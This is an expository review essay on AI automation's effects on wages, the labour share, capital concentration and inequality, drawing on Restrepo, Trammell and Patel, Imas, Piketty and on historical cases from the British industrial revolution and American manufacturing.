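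Automation can lower wages by taking over tasks that used to need people. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), better AI still raises wages unless firms can replace workers with AI much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come largely from earlier technology, so they are a weak guide to software that can do a whole job.

The case for complements also relies on people being necessary somewhere in production. A factory may have no workers on the floor, but people still mine the metal and build and repair the robots. To produce more, companies all along the supply chain have to hire, and their competition for workers supports wages. If machines could do every step, including making more machines, output could multiply without any hiring.

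Trammell tells Patel that even this would not settle what happens to the labour share. Suppose people spend $90 on goods with fully automated supply chains and $10 on live performances, and output of the automated goods grows tenfold. If people soon have enough of these goods, the price might fall by 95% relative to a concert ticket. Spending on them then drops to $45 for every $10 spent on performances, and the performers' share of all spending rises from 10% to 18%. If people keep finding uses for the goods and the price falls by only half, spending on them rises to $450 for every $10 spent on performances, and the performers' share drops to 2%.

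### Restrepo's world without bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens to wages when machines can do everything. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or compute, into any kind of useful work, with robots for the physical part. Each kind of work then has a finite cost in compute, and the total stock of compute keeps growing:

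work done = human work + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of human work)

He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth or becoming ever more expensive. He gives hospitality, crafts, design and the work of academic economists as possible examples.

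Restrepo proves that machines eventually enter all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of a growing economy. People may still do this work alongside machines. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

Wages then depend on how much compute a person saves. Suppose replacing a technician takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could produce $5,000 worth of goods a year in another use. No employer would pay the technician more than $50,000 a year, since compute could do the job for that amount. Competition keeps the wage from falling much below $50,000, because at a lower wage other employers would hire technicians to free up compute. In supplementary work that hasn't been automated, people earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would have automated the work.

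With 100 such technicians, the economy changes as follows when compute grows:

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls in this table, and demand never falls short because Restrepo assumes competitive markets that use all labour and compute. But almost all the growth goes to the owners of the compute.

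His figures suggest the process could take a while. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest estimate for a brain, that capacity equals only 100,000 brains, so compute would have to grow tens of thousands of times to match the world's population. But brains are a crude measure, because a program that does a clerk's job may need far less compute than a simulation of the clerk. In that case, the labour share would fall much sooner.

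Restrepo also shows that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If 1% of the workforce used to earn $1 million between them, they could move to a zone without AGI and produce that $1 million in the old way. If they earned less in the new economy, the move would increase total output, and competitive markets leave no such gain unused. So their combined pay must be at least $1 million.

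The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to bid against data centres for both. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of such inputs, and says that wages and land rents combined would rise in any case. But that combined rise may not help tenants, who pay rent rather than receive it.

The guarantee covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose badly. If compute is the scarce factor, automation arrives gradually and total wages rise as it does. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each new algorithm takes effect at once. When machines can do the last task that required a skill, pay for that skill drops suddenly, because workers had earned a premium for being irreplaceable.

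Wages could also be lower than the model implies if people are awkward to fit into automated production. Patel imagines production lines designed around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Trammell agrees that one slow human step could delay the whole product or lower its quality. For example, a technician who saves $50,000 of compute but causes $30,000 of delays would be worth only $20,000.

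### Paying for a person

Restrepo anticipates the objection that some work needs a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could talk at any hour to an AI version of the world's best therapists that never tired and knew them perfectly. He thinks enough compute can make up for anything the AI lacks, so the human touch only makes a job more expensive to automate. If some buyers refused a machine at any price, the ceiling on wages for that work would disappear. If people kept spending, say, a fifth of their income on it, pay would rise with income.

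Imas thinks many buyers will want a person. His "relational sector" covers all goods and services where human involvement is part of what the customer pays for. He points to Starbucks, which automated its cafés and cut staff, then decided that was a mistake and hired more baristas. One company's reversal proves little, but Imas also makes a broader argument based on income elasticity, the percentage by which purchases of something rise when income rises by 1%. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share on things with a low income elasticity, such as food, and a larger share on things with a high one. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to these income effects, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

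Imas expects relational goods to have an especially high income elasticity because people want what others can't have, and the desire to be ahead of others is hard to satisfy. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for the same good when the researchers barred others from buying it.

A later experiment with Graelin Mandel tested whether AI weakens this effect. Different groups bid real money for a physical art print described as made by a person or with AI, and as either the only copy or one of many (500, Imas told Patel). Imas writes in his essay that being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44% and that of the AI-made print by 21%, but he told Patel that the number of copies made "no difference" to the value of AI-made prints. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value when a person made the print.

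The experiment is better evidence of why people value unique objects than of how many workers they will hire. An artist earns the 44% premium by selling one copy instead of 500. Imas extends the idea to nurses, teachers and therapists, whose attention nobody can copy, but bids for prints don't measure how much patients would pay to keep a human nurse.

Other experiments have found no extra willingness to pay for human involvement. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a market for simple computer games across three studies with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI wrote the instructions for other games. Players in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designs. Games by professionals in creative industries also sold for less than the AI's.

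Some players were told which games had a human designer. Across the studies, they offered 6.0 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, compared with 6.8 cents more among players who weren't told, a difference well within chance. Most of those who were told could recall it afterwards, so they had not missed the label. Telling players that their payment would go to the human designer made no difference either.

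Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a person or by an AI. Readers judged the story worse when it was labelled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. People may therefore say they prefer human work more often than they pay extra for it.

These results weaken the case for a human premium in digital entertainment. We can infer less from them about care or teaching, where the customer meets the worker. In the games experiment, AI also wrote the code for the human designs, and Imas would expect any AI involvement to make a product seem less special.

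Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, reports that the relational sector employs nearly 50 million Americans, a figure that counts everyone in such occupations. But Imas regards the work of doctors and teachers as about half relational, with the other half open to automation. If AI takes over half of a doctor's working day, patients will have to want twice as many appointments, or appointments twice as long, to keep every doctor busy. Imas told Lichtenberg that his hopeful scenario depends on the speed of change, because workers need time to change jobs.

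### New things to buy from machines

In a comment on *What will be scarce?*, Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor people today may mislead us about the future, because new goods keep appearing, as in his Mongolian example. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet almost none of total spending still goes to performers.

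Imas answers that performers are the wrong example, since education, care and hospitality have grown into large parts of the economy. He is right about their size, but these sectors may have grown because customers value the human contact or because no machine could teach a child or wash a patient. Past spending can't show which, since customers had no alternative to a person. Researchers could address the question directly by asking people what they would pay for a service with and without a person in each task, as Imas suggests to Patel.

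Imas and Trammell also disagree less than they seem to. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell thinks a negligible share is more likely, but says it could go either way.

### Whose dollar hires more people

If AI moves income to owners, demand for human work will depend more on what they buy. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), Joachim Hubmer compares the spending of different income groups in the United States with the labour used to produce what they buy. He finds that rich households buy more human work with each dollar they consume. Growth therefore tends to raise the demand for labour, but he finds that cheaper equipment has tended to lower it. In *Trading Down and the Business Cycle* (2019), Nir Jaimovich, Sergio Rebelo and Arlene Wong found a related pattern in the Great Recession, when households switched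 to cheaper restaurants and products. These take less labour to produce, so the switch deepened the loss of jobs.

Rich people might buy fewer services if they stopped working. Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa, in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets* (2013), argue that highly paid workers buy cleaning, childcare and restaurant meals partly because they could earn a lot in the time it would take to do this work themselves. A lawyer who lost her job to AI but lived well on dividends would have more time to cook, so she might eat out less.

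The larger problem is that owners consume less of each dollar than workers do. The table below follows $100 of income, all spent on consumption or investment. It assumes that 60 cents of each dollar workers spend on consumption pays for human work, compared with 65 cents for owners. Of each dollar spent on investment goods, 50 cents goes to labour today, close to Trammell's figure for American computers and electronics, and 5 cents does once machines build nearly all the machines.

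| Who receives the $100 | Consumed | Invested | Pay for human work today | Pay when machines build machines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worker | $90 | $10 | $59.00 | $54.50 |
| Owner who mostly consumes | $80 | $20 | $62.00 | $53.00 |
| Owner who mostly reinvests | $30 | $70 | $54.50 | $23.00 |

Total spending is $100 in every row. Today, who receives the money makes little difference to the demand for labour, because people still do much of the work of building a data centre or a chip factory. Once machines do that work, an owner's reinvestment supports less than half the wages that the worker's spending did. The investment that prevents a demand shortfall would then do little for employment. If machines also took over more of the work behind consumer goods, the last column would be lower in every row.

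Patel describes the same danger as a leak. Baristas and tutors buy some services from each other, but they also buy machine-made goods, and the machines that make those goods don't buy services in return. If people in human services spend 30 cents of each dollar on one another's work and the rest on machine-made goods, $100 of purchases by owners supports about $143 of income in those services ($100 ÷ 0.7). If the owners stop buying, that income disappears. Wider ownership would make that income less dependent on a few people's tastes, since more households could use their own dividends to pay for a tutor or a meal out.

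Imas expects owners to eventually switch from investing to consuming, because the return on data centres will fall once people have enough of what the centres produce. Trammell expects most of the wealth to end up with people who always want to accumulate more, in which case nearly all their spending would go to machines. Who is right depends partly on whether wealth becomes more concentrated.

### Has AI reduced employment yet?

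Most of the evidence so far concerns generative AI, which produces text, code and images, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%, even though many of the workers used chatbots.

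Studies that look separately at young workers find larger effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do a task outright instead of helping a person with it.

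Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum studied about 285,000 American firms in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior staff, while senior employment kept growing. AI may not explain the whole difference, because adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates.

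Both sets of findings can be true. New graduates in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so even a sharp fall in their hiring barely moves an average for all workers, and it doesn't show up in layoff counts. Imas is also sceptical of some reported AI layoffs, and tells Patel that companies may cut staff to avoid looking behind the times, even when the cuts leave them worse off. Meng and Chen found that a study that detects no fall in employment may be too imprecise to rule out a large one.

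## Does ownership of capital spread or concentrate as machines replace labour?

If most income came from capital, the number of people who could afford to buy things, including one another's services, would depend on how many people owned capital. Ownership is already concentrated. Whether it becomes more so depends on how quickly large fortunes grow compared with small ones, how often families lose their fortunes, and whether people who start with nothing can still save.

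### Piketty's argument

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations unless something interrupts the process, such as a war, heavy taxation or a spendthrift heir. He summarised the cause as r > g, meaning that the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. A fortune that earns 5% a year and reinvests four-fifths of the proceeds grows by 4%, so it keeps getting larger relative to an economy growing at 2%. Piketty added that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments outperformed smaller ones, and he attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

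Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They compare capital to water in a desert where a few families own all the wells. A family that digs another well earns more, but if every family keeps digging, water eventually becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Machines have worked in much the same way because they needed people to run them. As owners built more machines per worker, each machine earned less and wages rose.

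The evidence mostly supports this account of the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Piketty's main contrary evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce but its share of income dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades, and that the pattern disappears in Matthew Rognlie's figures, which exclude housing and allow for depreciation.

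The correction stops working once machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Owners can then keep reinvesting without running short of workers, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

### How unequal incomes could become

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth, and its coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

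People own different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually a modest home, which would be of little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of publicly traded shares is well over 0.9. They get 0.90 by assuming that ownership is equal within each of four wealth groups, but the true figure would be higher because ownership within the top 1% is far from equal.

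Differences in saving and returns could then widen the gap further. Suppose one family has $200,000 and another has $2 million, and neither earns a wage. The poorer family earns a 5% return each year and saves a fifth of it, so its wealth grows by 1% a year. The table shows what happens over 30 years if the richer family does the same, saves more, or earns a higher return.

| Richer family | Poorer family's wealth after 30 years | Richer family's wealth after 30 years | Ratio |
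|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Saves 20%, earns 5% | $270,000 | $2.70 million | 10 |
| Saves 20%, earns 7% | $270,000 | $3.04 million | 11 |
| Saves 60%, earns 5% | $270,000 | $4.85 million | 18 |
| Saves 60%, earns 7% | $270,000 | $6.87 million | 25 |

With these numbers, the difference in saving matters much more than the difference in returns, and wages matter more still. If the poorer family also earned $60,000 a year from work and saved a fifth of that, it would have $687,000 after 30 years, and the ratio in the last row would be 10, the same as at the start. So the ratio between two families' wealth can stay the same even if they save and invest very differently, as long as the poorer one has a salary. If automation took away the salary and quadrupled both families' returns, the ratio would reach about 325.

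Trammell and Patel expect rich investors to keep their advantage in returns because fast-growing companies often stay private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A modern firm's value increasingly lies in its technology, which large investors can pay experts to assess but small savers can't. New firms have helped to break up old fortunes because founders and early employees receive a share of the gains. This effect would end if AI systems owned by existing investors founded the new firms instead.

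Trammell was less worried about private firms in his 2026 interview with Patel. He pointed out that, excluding tiny companies, well under 20% of the market by value is private, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both looked likely to go public soon. He expects investing in the whole market to become easier over time. If he is right, the difference in saving would remain, and it accounts for most of the divergence in the table.

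### Do family fortunes last?

An earlier objection to Piketty also applies to Trammell and Patel. Arnott and Bernstein (2015) argued that r > g makes dynasties richer only if they never spend the money, give it away, pay tax on it, invest it badly or divide it among several heirs, all of which they do in practice.

Clark and Cummins (2025), in *How Long do Wealth Shocks Persist?*, measured how long the effect of family size on wealth lasts. Rich English couples who married before 1880 did not plan the size of their families, so whether a child shared an inheritance with one sibling or nine was nearly random. Family size strongly affected how much wealth the children had when they died, but the effect vanished in less than three generations.

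That is good evidence against permanent dynasties in England since 1700. It is weaker evidence about an automated economy, because an heir with nine siblings could enter a profession and earn some of the money back. Trammell and Patel argue that when no one can earn a fortune by working, a family that spends its capital will never recover it. They also expect the rich to rely more on trusts that prevent heirs from spending too fast.

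Dividing estates among children reduces the ratio of rich to poor heirs' wealth only if the rich have more children than the poor. If both families in the table have three children, each rich heir still has 25 times as much as each poor one.

Imas doubts that many people want to accumulate money for its own sake, noting that past tycoons sought admiration and built libraries. Trammell replies that a few people have always wanted to, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel adds that the Rockefellers' descendants might have been trillionaires if they could have bought an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large company. Without one, a family that missed the few firms responsible for most of the growth fell behind.

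### Would returns stay high?

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way, but not that it must approach 100%. Unless human work became worthless, the share could approach 100% only if owners kept adding capital forever. Each new machine would have to earn enough to cover its loss of value and pay savers the 3% to 5% a year they want for waiting. Advanced AI hardware can lose 30% of its value in a year because better models replace it, so it would have to earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, owners would stop accumulating capital, perhaps with its share at 70% or 80%.

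Albrecht is right that easy replacement of workers is not enough to push labour's share to zero, but obsolescence is a weaker barrier to that than his figures suggest. If a chip loses value because next year's chips are cheaper, the same savings will buy more chips next year. Trammell makes a similar point to Patel about robots, whose number could grow very fast while their price collapsed.

A capital share of 75% would not prevent extreme inequality either. If the Gini coefficient was 0.75 for capital income and 0.4 for wages, and the same people were at the top of both, the coefficient for all income would be about 0.66, still above South Africa's record. Albrecht's other main objection is that Trammell and Patel's proposed global tax on capital could lower wages.

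Other replies question whether such inequality would matter. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could satisfy every material desire. He also doubts that today's property law would survive this, and expects people to keep paying for human company and human art. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, would happily live on a thousand times his present wealth while somebody else owned a galaxy. But he also points out that people with no capital and no wage would starve however cheap goods became, unless somebody gave them an income. The workers on Imas's island are in that position, so the abundance Thompson describes would not be enough to help them.

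Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he disputes the premises, especially the assumption that humans would still own the capital. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the essay that AI systems would know far more than human investors about where to put money, so the human share of capital would more likely fall towards zero.

### Automation and the return on wealth

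The debate about dynasties can make it seem that inequality stays under control as long as families keep losing their fortunes. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, give a reason to doubt this. In their model, a fixed proportion of households lose all their wealth each year, through a failed investment, for example, or an heir who spends everything. They start again with only their wages. In the long run:

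return on wealth = impatience + (chance of losing everything × reluctance to postpone consumption × capital share after depreciation)

All capital in the model began as savings from wages. When automation makes production depend more on capital, people who start with nothing have to save faster, and they will do so only if the return is higher. Suppose impatience is 5% a year, the chance of losing everything is 4% and reluctance to postpone consumption is 2. If the capital share rises from 25% to 35%, the return rises from 7% to 7.8%.

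The higher return makes surviving fortunes grow faster. In the simplest version of the model, if everyone earned the same wage, the top 1% would receive 10% of all income when the capital share was 50%, and 63% when it was 90%. The chance of losing a fortune doesn't affect these figures, because more frequent losses raise the return, and the faster growth of the remaining fortunes exactly offsets the losses. The families at the top would keep changing, but the gap between them and everyone else would still grow as machines replaced labour.

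The return on capital also affects wages. Suppose an economy produces $100, with $65.50 going to workers and $34.50 to capital, and automation saves resources worth $2.50. If the cost of renting capital rises by 10%, owners gain $3.45 on the capital they already have. That is more than automation saved, so workers lose about $1. In models where nobody loses a fortune, extra saving eventually brings the return back to its old level, and workers receive the whole $2.50. Albrecht uses that assumption as his benchmark.

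Moll and colleagues applied the simple model to the United States, using a capital share of 34.5% in 1980 and 43% in 2014. In the model, that increase raises output by 11% and the return on wealth from 6.5% to 7.2%, but leaves the average wage 1% lower. In a fuller version with risky investments, automation accounts for about 75% of the estimated rise in inequality among top incomes.

Moll and colleagues estimate that wealthy investors' overall return rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which is consistent with the model. Interest rates on government bonds fell over the same period, but wealthy investors mostly hold other assets. The 75% figure is less secure because it depends on automation having caused the whole measured fall in the labour share, and part of that fall may come from changes in accounting.

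### When the young can't afford to save

*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two colleagues, describes the opposite danger, in which capital disappears instead of becoming concentrated among a few owners. As Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, people in the model work when young, either writing software or providing services that need no machines, such as a priest's. They save part of their pay, live on the savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. The capital in use at any time is therefore whatever the previous generation saved from its wages.

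Then software becomes more durable. At first each program is worth more, so coders earn more, and saving and investment rise. But old programs keep running, so firms need fewer new ones. Young coders have to compete with programs written by people who have retired or died, so their pay falls. If a generation saves 30% of its wages and those wages drop from $100 to $60, it leaves $18 of capital instead of $30. With less equipment, the next generation produces, earns and saves less.

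The simulation described earlier follows this course, with income booming and then falling below where it began. The cause is too little saving, although Kotlikoff calls the problem a lack of demand. A much higher saving rate reverses the result, because the young then invest most of the early boom in pay in equipment, which makes new software more valuable and supports the wages of later coders. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) uses a related model and finds that a small improvement in robots can leave later generations worse off, while a large one makes them better off. Moving income between generations can let all of them gain.

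The result depends on the assumption that parents leave their children nothing. Kotlikoff defends this by pointing to the public debts and environmental damage that older generations pass on. He also reports that journals have repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural. The assumption looks doubtful for the United States, where the rich do much of the saving and many leave large estates. If they continue to do so, the capital stock will survive, but its ownership will concentrate as Trammell and Patel expect. The collapse in *Robots Are Us* is more likely if heirs spend their inheritances and nobody else earns enough to replace the lost savings.

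### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries having plenty of labour but using it inefficiently. A worker who gets a modern machine and learns to run it can produce several times as much, so a country can grow quickly by importing equipment and methods that others have already developed.

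If a machine needs no worker, investors have no reason to put it where wages are low. Trammell and Patel credit this point to Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who made it in 2021. Suppose people in one country own $300,000 of capital each, people in another own $15,000 each, and both earn the same rate of return and save the same share of their income. If neither has income from work, the second country's income per person would stay at 5% of the first's indefinitely. Imas adds that rich countries could use automation to make the goods they now import, so poorer countries would lose customers.

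Oil and minerals would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because energy is plentiful there. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Whether ownership spreads or concentrates depends largely on who profits from AI. Imas contrasts electricity, where most of the gains went to the people and firms that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept most of them. If AI is like electricity, and free models remain only a few months behind the best ones, Nigerian firms could use it to move past older methods, as Nigerians did when they took up mobile banking faster than Germans. They would still have to pay the owners of the computing power they use.

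Trammell's first recommendation for countries outside the AI industry is to buy shares in it soon, through a national fund or by subsidising citizens' investments. If automation raised returns sharply, even small holdings would help. A stake of $1,000 per person pays $50 a year at a 5% return and $300 at 30%. But many poor countries owe more to foreigners than they own abroad. If interest rates rose along with returns, refinancing those debts would cost more, leaving them less money to buy shares.

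## Who gained from earlier leaps in productivity?

Few workers in the past owned shares or machinery, so new technology could make most of them richer only through higher pay, cheaper goods or public spending. In the long run it did, mostly through pay. But some people never found jobs as good as the ones they lost, and others waited most of their working lives for a real rise in wages.

### Engels' pause

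In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels accused manufacturers of growing rich on their workers' misery. The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *Engels' pause* (2009) that Engels was largely right about what he had seen. According to the estimates Allen uses, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, or what wages could buy, rose by 12%. Real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

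Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new methods needed mills and engines, and a fast-growing population needed houses and streets in the industrial towns. Employers could not easily replace capital by hiring more people. By Allen's estimate for 1810, a 10% rise in the cost of capital relative to labour would have led them to use only about 2% less capital per worker. Owners could therefore charge a lot for the use of their capital.

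High profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents. At those rates, the shift in income that Allen finds between 1770 and 1850 would have raised investment from about 7% of national income to almost 10%. By the mid-19th century there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to grow with output. When Allen simulates the same period without population growth, wages hardly lag behind output, because there are fewer new workers to house and equip.

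In Allen's account, owners saved too little, and firms had good uses for all of those savings. This is the opposite of a demand shortfall, but the model can't rule one out because it doesn't include unemployment.

Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was much milder. Crafts helped to produce the output estimates that Allen used, and he calculates that they imply growth of 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. Estimates of real wages differ far more:

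| Who made the estimate | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---:|
| Charles Feinstein (1998) | 12% |
| Robert Allen (2007) | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) | 35% |
| Gregory Clark (2010) | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, workers' wages rose more than their output did. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some places and worse in others, and that even Clark's wage estimates show a period of stagnation. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates, but he disagrees with Allen, mainly about prices.

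Suppose a mill hand's wage stays at 10 shillings a week and the price of bread stays the same, while cloth falls from 12 pence a yard to 8. The employer's cost for a week's work rises from the value of 10 yards of cloth to the value of 15. Labour's share of the mill's sales may not have fallen. But the mill hand spends most of the wage on bread, so is hardly better off.

Something similar happened across Britain. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44%. Wages rose by 27% relative to the prices of what workers bought, but by 40% relative to the prices of what Britain produced. Foreign customers received part of the difference, because cotton goods became so cheap that a given quantity of British exports paid for 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

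Labour's share of national income, measured relative to the prices of British output, was 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840, whereas Allen had estimated 49% for 1840. Crafts agrees that profits grew, from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but by his figures landowners bore the loss, as their share fell from 22% to 9%. The evidence for a long lag in living standards is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that income moved from workers to capitalists is weak. If no such shift occurred, we can learn little from the period about how one would affect spending.

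Crafts also warns against treating the industrial revolution as a precedent for AI, because productivity grew too slowly then. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, and their largest effect came almost a hundred years after James Watt's patent.

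The gains eventually reached workers mainly through wages. Few workers owned capital, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harder to get. On Allen's figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was about 45 when real wages began to rise. They rose because profits were reinvested in new mills and railways, which needed workers. Trammell and Patel point out that reinvestment would not have the same effect on wages if machines could build and run the next factory alone.

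### Weavers and threshers

Averages don't show what happened to people in particular trades. Handloom weavers at first gained from mechanisation, because spinning machines gave them cheap yarn. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 they were earning 75 pence again. The number of weavers kept growing for years after their pay had peaked. It rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850.

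Threshing by hand (beating the grain loose from the husks) provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one ten times. Labourers in Kent began to riot in August 1830, and over the next two years the "Captain Swing" riots spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest.

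Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added reports from farm surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, but summer unemployment was no different.

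Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or bought them in places that were prone to unrest for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more violent before the machines spread. This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, though the size of the effect is less certain. The soil comparison implies more than six extra riots for each recorded machine, but the records come from advertisements and most machines were never advertised, so each recorded machine probably represents several.

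The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. These animals were a form of capital, and they may have made the loss of winter wages easier to bear. The state first responded to the riots by sending in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An early version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting then slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted.

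### Cotton, steel and cars

The factories in the towns that offered other work were automating too. James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains how an industry can replace labour for decades and still hire. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. American steelmakers and carmakers also added workers for decades while their productivity grew quickly. These industries later shed most of their jobs as they kept automating. Firms weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of the fall since the mid-1990s.

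Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product much more than others. A family might pay $10 a yard for cloth for its first set of clothes, $5 for a second set and $1 for curtains. When the price falls from $12 to $4, the family goes from buying nothing to buying two sets of clothes. When it falls from 90 cents to 10, the family buys nothing more because it already has the curtains. Bessen fitted a model of this kind to more than a century of data and estimated the price elasticity of demand at each end:

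| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. The model's close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it seems, because smooth curves often fit two series that both rise for a century. The general pattern is more certain, because an industry that became far more productive while adding workers must have sold much more.

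In *Automation and Jobs*, a longer version of the work, Bessen (2017) expected computers to eliminate more jobs in manufacturing, where people's wants were closer to being satisfied. Between 1984 and 2007, American manufacturing industries that used more computers lost jobs, while other industries that used more computers gained a few.

Customers gained through lower prices, and for several decades workers also gained through jobs. Bessen is optimistic about AI only for the ten or twenty years after 2019, because demand for services could level off as demand for cloth did. He also assumes that people keep part of each job. Once a machine does a whole job, higher sales create no more work in it. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that automation had largely eliminated by 2010.

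### The 1920s and the Depression

By 1929 there were about three cars for every four American households. Factories had replaced steam power with electric motors, and Alexander Field estimates that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s. Manufacturers produced over 50% more in 1929 than in 1919 with about the same number of workers.

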